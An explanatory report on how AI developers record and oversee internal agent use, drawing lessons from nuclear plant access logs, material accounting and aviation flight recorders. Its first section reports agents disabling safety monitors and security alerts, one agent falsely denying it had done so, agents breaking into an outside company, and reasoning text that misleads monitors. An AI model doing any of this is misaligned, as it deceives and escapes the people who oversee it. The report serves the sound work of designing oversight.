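# How AI developers log, monitor and review their own use of powerful AI systems

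## Internal use of AI systems and the records it leaves

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them to write software, run research and manage their own computers, often before anyone outside the company has access. Much of this work now goes to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. Customers do not see this internal work, and anyone who later wants to know what an agent did, whether an engineer, a safety team or a regulator, has to rely on the records it left.

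In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. They had little public evidence, but could cite GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but is not yet in operation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, in which the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), then internal deployment, then external deployment. In practice, the border between research and internal deployment is blurry. For example, Transformer's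 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July 2026, treats two OpenAI incidents as failures of internal deployment, although one of them began in a test of hacking skills.

A model in internal use may lack the safeguards of its public version. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. For research, they often keep a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Stix and colleagues called their account of internal safeguards speculative because outsiders could not inspect them in 2025. OpenAI has since supplied some evidence. According to Transformer, the models in OpenAI's hacking test ran without guardrails. This doesn't show how much of employees' daily work uses such versions.

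Internal use also comes with broader permissions. An outside customer reaches the model through an interface that limits, meters and logs each request. Kwon and Casper write that inside the company, an agent may read private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems, while an employee may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how the model behaves. Some of that work goes into building the next model. A flaw introduced there can pass into systems that the public later uses, and nobody outside the company can notice it early, because an internal system doesn't get the user complaints, independent testing and press coverage that a public product does.

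Only the developers can measure how much they use AI internally, and all the figures here come from them. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that its Claude models write over 80% of its internal code. That percentage depends on what the company counts, and in January Kwon and Casper had already reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the figure at about 90%. By July, OpenAI had disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Outsiders cannot tell from any of these figures how much the agents had permission to do.

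### Two hazards

Records of internal use should expose people who misuse a powerful system. An employee with proper access, or an intruder with a stolen password, can use a capable model for a harmful purpose. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who subtly alters training data so that later models carry a hidden loyalty to that employee. Transformer raises the possibility of an insider who uses a well-behaved model to hand the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, to a foreign government. In such cases the wrong lies in who asked and why, and the agent may do exactly what it was asked to do. The transcript, which is the full record of one agent session (instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results), can therefore read like competent routine work.

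The other hazard is an agent that acts outside its task even though the person in charge has done nothing wrong. This is a form of misalignment, which is AI behaviour that departs from what the system's developers or users intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists kinds of misalignment that the company tests for, including bypassing an explicit denial, concealing an obstacle from the user, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. An agent that helps with experiments could also do subtle damage by adjusting a few numbers or burying an inconvenient result. Transformer points out that this is very hard to catch in research, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

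In two cases at OpenAI in October 2026, AI agents disabled monitoring during ordinary coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the company's security team while repairing a testing system. It treated an instruction not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat application, as a reason to switch them off. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has yet to establish whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

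The hazards can overlap. Kwon and Casper note that an employee may accidentally redirect a system towards harm through a badly designed prompt, and it is debatable how much of the 3 October case was due to a loose instruction and how much to a misreading of it. The difference still matters for the design of monitoring (examining records, by machine or by people, to find behaviour that needs a response), because software that compares an agent's actions with its instructions will miss a thief whose clear instructions the agent follows, while software that looks for strange accounts and odd hours will miss an authorised engineer whose agent deletes a safeguard during normal working hours.

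### The records of one agent session

In the Astra case, an engineer asked an agent to move a program from one codebase to another, and the agent removed a monitor in the process. OpenAI has not published every record of that session, so the account below is partly a reconstruction of the records such a job would leave.

An access log records which account entered a system, when, and with which permissions. It does not show who used the account, so a thief with a stolen password leaves the same entry as the owner. The log is also harder to use when agents start other agents, because the last account in the chain may belong to a piece of software, and the reviewer has to trace it back to a person.

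The next record is the permission grant, in which the engineer or an automatic rule allows the agent to read one codebase and change another. It records the limits of the agent's authority and, in a well-kept system, who agreed to them. In this case, a reviewer could use it to check whether the agent needed anyone's approval to access or change monitoring code. It does not show whether the agent used the permission, or used it sensibly.

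The prompt comes closest to showing what the person wanted, so it is the most useful record for distinguishing misuse from misalignment. If the engineer asked for the monitor to be removed, the reviewer can ask the engineer why. But a person with bad intentions can word a request innocently or spread it over several sessions. The relevant instruction may also have come much earlier. In the 3 October case, the agent relied on an earlier instruction about searching Slack messages, and a reviewer who read only the latest request might have found no explanation for the agent's actions.

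Another record is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In the October cases, a log of actions alone would contain a changed setting and a deletion. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both cases the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Such reasoning helps distinguish a careless copy from something closer to a decision, but it is also the record that calls for the most suspicion. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that models such as Astra have gained control over what their reasoning text reveals. It also reports evidence that a plausible justification can mislead a monitor. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems,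 found that in one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had the chain of thought and about 50% when it did not. One incident is thin evidence for a general rule, but it is reason enough for a developer to check actions separately from the reasoning that accompanies them.

Tool calls are the commands the agent issues and the results that come back. In the migration job, they would show the agent opening the reference program, copying from it and saving a version without the monitor. But one command can start a script that takes a hundred further actions, and the transcript contains only the command and whatever the script printed.

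Network equipment keeps a separate record of which machines exchanged data, when and how much. An agent without access to that equipment cannot edit the record. Diario TI reports that OpenAI compares transcripts with network logs for sensitive work. A connection that no tool call explains is a good reason to investigate further. But encryption often hides the content of the traffic, and removing a monitor may produce no unusual traffic.

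The last record is the code change, which version-control software stores line by line with an account name and a time. A reviewer can check the agent's statement that it had left the monitor in place against the lines it removed. The record does not show why the agent removed them, and it does not cover actions that do not change code, such as reading confidential data or submitting a form on someone else's website.

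These records are much less useful if nothing links their entries. If the access log identifies the engineer, but the code change lists only a service account and no session number connects the two, a reviewer may know what happened but not on whose authority. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which a later reviewer can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority.

### Six steps from record to control

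A record by itself stops nothing. It becomes a control only if a developer can get through six steps.

1. Capture: a system writes the activity down as it happens. Work that an agent does outside the recorded environment never enters the trail.
2. Preservation: the record stays complete and unaltered until someone needs it. This depends on retention (how long the developer keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it) and on whether the person or agent under review can edit it. Anthropic noticed only on 28 September 2026 that one of its models had sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, a gap of 72 days. A sixty-day limit on transcripts would have erased the evidence first.
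3. Detection: software or a person picks the troubling record out of the rest. What matters here is coverage, the share of relevant activity that monitoring actually examines, and also speed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a series of automatic layers that lead up to a human response.
4. Human review: a person with enough context decides what an alert means. In OpenAI's first five months of monitoring, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in ten thousand of the sessions, so reviewers depend heavily on what the software selects.
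5. Action: someone stops the session, withdraws a permission, repairs the damage or takes the model out of use. OpenAI did the last of these with an internal model that had posted benchmark results publicly against instructions, and later redeployed it internally with improved safeguards.
6. Outside check: someone whom the developer does not control examines the records and tests whether the earlier steps worked.

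Suppose the agent in the migration job removes the monitor and only one step in the developer's oversight fails. If the developer didn't record the agent's activity, there is nothing to examine. If the developer deletes transcripts after thirty days and someone has doubts in the second month, the reviewer finds altered code and no explanation. Even a complete transcript doesn't help if no monitor covers migration jobs and nobody reads it. If an alert goes out, the person who receives it may accept the agent's denial and close the case. Or the reviewer may understand what happened but have no authority to restore the monitor, so the work continues without it.

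In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI recorded enough of the intrusion to replay the agents' behaviour later, but it had no misalignment monitors active on the evaluations where the intrusion began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way, according to OpenAI's account in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its most advanced models while it strengthened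 containment.

Without outside review, a developer can still catch and correct an agent, but nobody else can confirm that it did, or learn when managers saw an alert and did not act on it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who can use a developer's internal systems and speak to its staff much as an employee can. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the provision that gives METR misalignment monitoring records for a single training run, OpenAI's largest. It also notes that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

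In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. The article also reports OpenAI's answer that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. The objection about Slack is strong because monitoring records can show an assessor what the software flagged, but much of the evidence about human review and action is probably in messages between colleagues. California sued OpenAI the same week, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegation that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents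 showing a loss of control. Monitoring records from one training run would not be enough to check that number.

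## Nuclear plants: access control, operating logs and material accounting

Outsiders have checked nuclear power companies' internal records for decades. People who work at a reactor are the best placed to sabotage it or to hide a mistake in running it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, therefore requires each company to limit what its staff can do and to record what they do. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each site to plan for an attack with help from an insider, who might disable alarms or only pass on information.

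Much of the present system dates from after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization*, the agency first warned plants, then ordered them to control entry more tightly and monitor more closely where people went inside. *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), published in the Federal Register, turned the orders from those years into standing rules.

### Who may go in

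A plant has a fenced protected area and, inside it, vital areas, which house the equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation. eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 73.55, or 10 CFR 73.55) requires at least two physical barriers between vital equipment and anyone trying to reach it. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) lists what the company must find out about a person before granting them unescorted access.

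The plant verifies the identity of each person seeking access, questions their employers from the past three years, checks their full credit history and criminal record, and speaks to referees outside their family. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assesses them with a standardised test, and interviews those whose jobs are critical to safety or security, whatever their score. A reviewing official considers all of this and decides whether to grant access. The programme also covers anyone who could harm safety or security electronically, on site or remotely, such as a network administrator who never enters the plant.

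The checks continue after the person starts work. Everyone in the programme is trained to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues, takes a refresher about once a year, and must report any such behaviour. Employees must also report their own arrests, and the reviewing official reconsiders their access on the day the report arrives. Supervisors review each person every year. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in critical jobs, including reactor operators and plant network administrators. If a check is overdue, the company withdraws the person's access until the check is complete.

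The vital areas have a separate access list. A manager who directs a person's work must approve adding that person, and the company must update and re-approve the list at least every 31 days. So an engineer's access for one repair job should end within about a month, unless the manager confirms that the engineer still needs it.

### Entry records and the two-person rule

eCFR's *Records* (10 CFR 73.70) requires the company running a nuclear plant to log the person's name, badge number and times of entry and exit each time someone enters a vital area, and to keep the log for three years after the last entry in it. The regulation exempts the reactor control room, probably because a crew works there around the clock. It also requires a record of every alarm, including false alarms, with its type, location and time and the guards' response.

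A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take or approve a sensitive action. US power plants use it less than their reputation suggests. Section 73.55 requires it in vital areas only once the company has credible information about a threat. The company must then apply a "line-of-sight" version, in which nobody may be alone in a vital area and each person must be able to see the other. The rule always applies to mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. Two people must be in sight of each other whenever anyone needs the equipment that moves fresh assemblies of this fuel in the storage pool. Both the security shift supervisor and the operations shift manager must approve before anyone removes the locks on that equipment.

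The alarm system also has a permanent two-person rule, which is more directly relevant to AI. Every plant has two staffed alarm stations. An operator in one cannot change the status of a detector, or deactivate a lock on a door to a protected or vital area, without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other. The system has to indicate automatically when part of it fails, and staff test each intrusion alarm in use at least every seven days. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts on 3 October 2026 did not need anyone's agreement. An equivalent rule would have required another party's agreement, and a second session of the same model would have been a poor choice for that role because it might well have misread the same instruction in the same way.

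In an emergency, a company may suspend a security measure if this is immediately needed to protect public safety and nothing else would give equivalent protection. A licensed reactor operator of at least the rank the rules specify must approve the suspension beforehand, and the company must then report and document it.

### Logs, problem tracking and event reports

Control-room operators keep a running log of changes in reactor power, alarms and equipment that goes out of service or comes back. Auxiliary operators walk the plant on regular rounds, take readings and sign for what they have inspected. Appendix B to Part 50, which contains the quality assurance rules for nuclear plants, requires a company to keep operating logs and the results of inspections, tests and audits. Someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it, and the inspection record must identify who made the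 observation, the result, whether it was acceptable and what the company did about any deficiency.

Problems go into a corrective action programme, the plant's central system for recording faults and tracking them until they are fixed, so that a known fault doesn't linger because nobody has the job of fixing it. For a serious fault, Appendix B requires the company to find the cause, prevent a repeat, and report both to management. Section 73.55 extends the programme to security. At least every 24 months, people who don't run the security programme review every part of it. Their findings go into the corrective action programme, and their report goes to the plant manager and to corporate management at least one level above whoever runs the plant day to day. A separate rule in the eCFR requires the company to record a security event within 24 hours of discovering it, in either the corrective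 action programme or a dedicated log.

Companies must report more serious events to the NRC. Under the long-standing text of 10 CFR 50.72, a company that declares an emergency must notify the agency immediately, and within an hour at the latest. It has four hours for events such as an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight for certain others, such as a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working. Section 50.73 then requires a written report within 60 days that covers the sequence of events, the cause, the planned corrections and any similar events at the same plant. The early call lets the regulator respond during the event, and the later deadline for the written report gives the company time to find out what happened.

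Parts of this framework may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor rules that also covers quality assurance. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh aimed to send the commission a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In the NRC's announcement, Nieh said the aim was to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

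### Accounting for nuclear material

Access rules and logs cover what people do. Material accounting, under 10 CFR Part 74, covers the nuclear material itself and is meant to reveal a loss even when every other record looks normal. At a power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers. A factory that turns uranium powder into fuel cannot count its stock in that way. Powder sticks to pipes and filters, some of it leaves in waste, and no scale is perfect. So the factory draws up a balance for each period:

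inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The closing stock is what staff find when they measure everything. Suppose an invented factory has these figures, where the standard error is the typical size of the measurement mistake:

| | Uranium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400.0 | 0.30 |
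| Receipts | 150.0 | 0.10 |
| Shipments, including waste | 160.0 | 0.10 |
| Closing stock | 388.8 | 0.30 |

The books show 390.0 kg and the measurements 388.8 kg, so the inventory difference is 1.2 kg, which could be theft or error. If the errors in the four measurements are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.45 kg. For the plants with the most dangerous material, Part 74 sets the alarm threshold at three times this standard error, together with a minimum weight. Without the minimum, the threshold here is 1.34 kg, so the factory passes. If it had measured twice as precisely, the threshold would have been 0.67 kg and the same 1.2 kg would have triggered an investigation. If errors are normally distributed, a factory that has lost nothing would exceed the threshold about once in 370 inventories.

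A thief could take 0.3 kg in every period and stay far below the threshold each time. The factory can catch this by adding the periods together. Each closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so the errors in the intermediate stock measurements cancel. Over ten periods, the remaining errors come from the first opening measurement, the last closing one and the twenty sets of receipts and shipments. Their combined error is √(0.09 + 0.09 + 20 × 0.01), about 0.62 kg, which puts the threshold at 1.85 kg, well below the 3 kg the thief has taken. This works only if the errors are independent. A scale that always reads a little high at the shipping dock could hide a loss for years, so a factory also has to check and calibrate its instruments.

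### Inspection rounds that nobody made

On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire checked an auxiliary operator's log against the security department's computerised card-key records. The operator had marked several areas "SAT", for satisfactory, but the records showed that his card had not been used to enter some of them. NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) reports that an independent review team then examined logs, procedures and training material going back to when the plant received its full-power licence, and found further discrepancies. Some involved licensed operators, and some violated the plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits in its licence.

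Other companies then looked at their own records. Random checks at Millstone in Connecticut showed that several equipment operators had logged rounds they had not completed, while checks at the nearby Haddam Neck plant had found no such cases by the time of the notice. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, a random comparison of door records with logged rounds was already under way, and it found several more cases. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost his job, several resigned and others were suspended.

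The NRC then told its inspectors to examine the question at every site. *Verification of Plant Records* (NRC, October 1993) reports that at about 30 sites, at least one logged entry disagreed with the security computer. These disagreements don't prove fraud at 30 sites, because companies checked samples of different sizes, plants differed in how many doors had card readers, and some operators believed that their signature only confirmed that somebody had done the round. The inspections also found that some contractors' fire watches, who patrolled areas where fire protection wasn't working, had made incomplete or inaccurate records. A false entry by a fire watch could mean that an area had no fire protection at all.

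Management was partly responsible for the false entries. At one plant, operators could not reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, because they had to put on and take off protective clothing at each radiation-controlled area. When a shift required two tours, operators often did the first rigorously and the second much less so. A company that blames each false entry only on the employee's dishonesty would miss these problems and leave the next employee with the same schedule.

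The NRC issued violation notices to the companies without fines, partly because they had found the problems themselves or in audits after the 1992 notice, and had already disciplined the people involved. This gave companies some reason to look for problems, although aviation goes much further by letting people report them without punishment. The agency also warned that it might act against individuals in the future. Criminal penalties were also possible. NRC's *Conviction for Falsification of Security Training Records* (1987) reports that a federal court in Philadelphia convicted two former contract security employees of the Limerick plant.

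The Seabrook comparison worked because the operator controlled only one of the two records. He wrote the log himself, but the door system made its entries automatically, for a different department and a different purpose, and he could not add an entry for a door he had not opened. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, would not have helped, because the entry was already false when he wrote it. The door records exposed the false entry only when someone compared them with the log.

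A door record shows that a card opened a door, but not what the person who used the card did inside. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia failed to follow the procedure for a test of the reactor's shutdown instruments and then invented the data for the calibration sheet. Door records could not have shown that the data were invented, because the technicians could have been in the right room without following the procedure. To catch invented readings, a company needs a second measurement of the same quantity, such as an automatic trace from the instrument.

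For AI developers, an agent's summary of its own work is like the signed log sheet, and a network log or version-control history is like the door record. But if a developer gives an agent broad control of its infrastructure, the agent may also be able to alter that log or history, and the developer may not notice that the two records are no longer independent.

### Inspectors on the site

The NRC also typically keeps two resident inspectors at each plant (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Under 10 CFR 50.70, they get immediate access on the same terms as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way. Section 73.55 lets the NRC inspect, copy and remove any record that its rules require, including records held by a contractor. By contrast, the embedded evaluators at OpenAI have only the access that the company agreed to give them.

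Specialists also visit. The NRC spent about 4,500 hours on inspections at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in 2018, or roughly twelve hours a day, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The employee has an obvious interest in making that claim, and the record-falsification cases are partly evidence against it, since a company superintendent found the false entries at Seabrook. The NRC's contribution in those cases was to follow up a few local discoveries with a check of the whole industry, which no single company had the authority to do.

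This kind of oversight needs a lot of staff, and the NRC is losing them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that by May 2026 the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that those leaving were the most experienced. Nilsen describes a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said resident inspectors would not be affected. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, compares the danger to the situation in Japan before the Fukushima accident, where years of collusion between the government and the plant's owner included "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. The industry has its own safety group and a strong record, so the cuts may do less harm than she fears, but companies would have to do more of the checking themselves.

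### Reactors that never sell electricity

US nuclear law has no general exemption for internal use, so a research or test reactor needs an NRC licence even if it will never supply a customer. The Atomic Energy Act puts such reactors in a separate class and directs the agency to regulate them only as much as safety and security require. The builder first obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence. Kairos Power received a construction permit in December 2023 for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that will produce heat but no electricity, and needs separate permission to run it. Regulators therefore examine the reactor before its first run, when only its developers rely on it.

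Government projects are a growing exception. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders letting the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without direct NRC involvement, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from the two departments' demonstration reactors in commercial licence applications. Applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

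FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections to that rule. Critics said that the military's data may be classified, so civilian reviewers could be unable to check it, and that the demonstration projects may have worked to different risk thresholds. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that no safety requirement had changed. Similarly, when an AI developer offers months of internal use as evidence that a model is safe to release, the strength of that evidence depends largely on whether employees used the version that customers will get, with the same safeguards and permissions.

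### The nuclear analogy, for and against

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Much of that writing concerns weapons, arms races and treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas Hatz identifies. Critics of the analogy in the review object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development and that experts disagree about the risks. These objections are strongest against proposals for an international agency or treaty, and weaker against a rule about who may switch off an alarm.

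Material accounting can detect the theft of uranium because the thief leaves less of it behind. It cannot detect the copying of model weights, because the original file stays in place, so opening and closing stock match and the inventory difference is zero. A developer would have to watch for the copying itself, in access logs and network traffic. Recovering a stolen drum of uranium might end the problem, but recovering a stolen copy of the weights does not, because the thief may have made others.

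AI agents also act much faster than people. A 31-day review of an access list or a 24-hour deadline for recording an event suits people who walk through doors, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour. A person assigned to keep it in line of sight would see commands scroll past too fast to judge. A second person can still approve a few dangerous actions, such as changing a monitor or exporting weights, but not everything an agent does. Background checks are also hard to apply to agents, because an agent has no employment history to check and a developer may run thousands of sessions of one model, all with the same hidden fault.

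Each nuclear plant also works from an official description of the attack it might face, and has to identify the sets of equipment that attackers might target. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and their systems change much faster than a reactor does. Stix and colleagues included nuclear reactor research and development in their survey of hazardous industries, but gave more attention to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged closer to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

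The analogy is strongest where the nuclear rules deal with people and organisations. An engineer with valid credentials and bad intentions poses the same problem in a reactor building and an AI laboratory, and section 73.56 already covers people who could do harm remotely by computer. Two-party control of alarms, access that lapses unless a manager renews it, and checking a signed record against one that the signer can't edit don't depend on the presence of nuclear material. Hatz defends the comparison more broadly, arguing that many authors use nuclear history for purposes that don't require the two fields to be alike, and that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. One of her examples comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project. He found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite the security at Los Alamos, and he expects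 AI secrets to leak at a similar rate. If he is right, a developer should plan for access control to fail at some point and keep records good enough to show what got out.

Part of material accounting may still be useful for AI. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the AI counterpart of uranium, because chips are physical, scarce and countable. A developer could apply the same arithmetic to computing time. It would take the hours its chips could have run, subtract the hours that logged jobs used and the hours the chips stood idle, and investigate any remainder too large to be measurement error. This could expose a large unauthorised training run. It would almost certainly miss an agent that deletes a monitor during an approved job, because the deletion takes only a few seconds of computing time, which would be counted as part of the job.

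## Aviation: flight recorders, routine data review and test flights

Nuclear plants mostly record where people went and what they signed for. Airlines also record the work itself, second by second, and many review the data even when a flight went normally. Airlines, pilots and regulators have argued for decades over how long to keep these records and who may use them against whom, and AI developers now face both questions.

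### The two crash recorders

A large airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. One, the flight data recorder, stores sensor measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. An airliner built after August 2002 must record 88 kinds of measurement and keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the uses of the cockpit voice recorder in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule that lengthened the recording. A microphone, usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots, picks up their conversation, the engines, warnings and the clicks of switches. The recorder also stores radio calls and conversations with the cabin crew. An investigator can work out how fast the engines were turning from their sound, and what the pilots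 knew and intended from their conversation.

Both recorders write to memory chips inside an armoured, insulated capsule, which manufacturers usually put near the tail, where a crash tends to do less damage. Under current standards the capsule must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. An underwater beacon helps searchers find it at sea. The newest voice recorders also have a battery, so they keep recording if the aircraft loses electrical power. A recording can still be lost, because a voice recorder writes over the oldest sound once its memory is full.

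After a serious accident, the recorders usually go to a laboratory of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The FAA can obtain the data through the NTSB. If the NTSB isn't investigating, the FAA can take the voice recorder and returns it to the owner afterwards. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, but it may release a transcript of the relevant parts.

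### The lost recording of flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), four bolts that should have held the plug had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and someone closed it without refitting the bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have specified the inspection needed afterwards. Nobody created one, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the plug.

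The cockpit voice recorder was working normally. Alaska's manual told pilots to pull its circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as the aircraft was secure after an accident, but the crew didn't. By the time maintenance staff pulled it, the recorder had overwritten the sound of the plug coming off and about the first 80 minutes that followed. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at a news conference covered by the Los Angeles Times (2024).

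The data recorder had kept about 68 hours of data, including the whole accident flight. A third device, the quick access recorder, held data from the accident flight and the eight before it. Airlines use this recorder for routine analysis, and it needs no crash protection. Boeing engineers could therefore help the NTSB work out how an unbolted plug had stayed in place for so long while moving upwards by fractions of an inch.

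Investigators established the cause of the accident without the voice recording, mainly from the damaged metal and the factory's history of the aircraft, but they lost evidence about the emergency itself. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone, and the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise was responsible. The recording might have shown whether the problem was faulty equipment or a gap in the pilots' training, which would call for different remedies.

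Overwriting is a particular problem for near misses. A bad crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft stays powered, often flies on, and records over the event. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them were into runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. After a close call at Austin, Texas, in February 2023, both aircraft kept operating, and investigators lost both recordings.

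### From two hours to twenty-five

The voice recorders that regulators introduced in 1966 kept 30 minutes of sound, and the requirement later rose to two hours. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. Its recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, and in 2018 the NTSB recommended a 25-hour minimum for new aircraft. The UN's aviation body had already adopted that standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and Europe has an equivalent rule.

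The United States moved more slowly. The FAA proposed the change in December 2023, a month before flight 1282, and Congress wrote it into law in May 2024. The FAA's final rule followed on 2 February 2026, and FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) fixed only typographical, grammatical and formatting errors in it. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives the present deadlines:

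| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New aircraft in airline service, or of an airliner type with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

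The second and third rows apply only to aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder. The duty to refit existing airliners comes directly from the 2024 law, so the FAA can enforce it without writing another rule. The Boeing from flight 1282 is one of these existing airliners. An airline may keep flying an older aircraft with a two-hour recorder for several more years.

The delay over existing aircraft was partly about money. The longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. For the existing fleet, the FAA assumed 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each, or about $582 million in equipment. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft that would need one, which at the same price comes to about $338 million. L3Harris, which made the recorder on flight 1282 and would presumably gain from a refit, put the number lower still.

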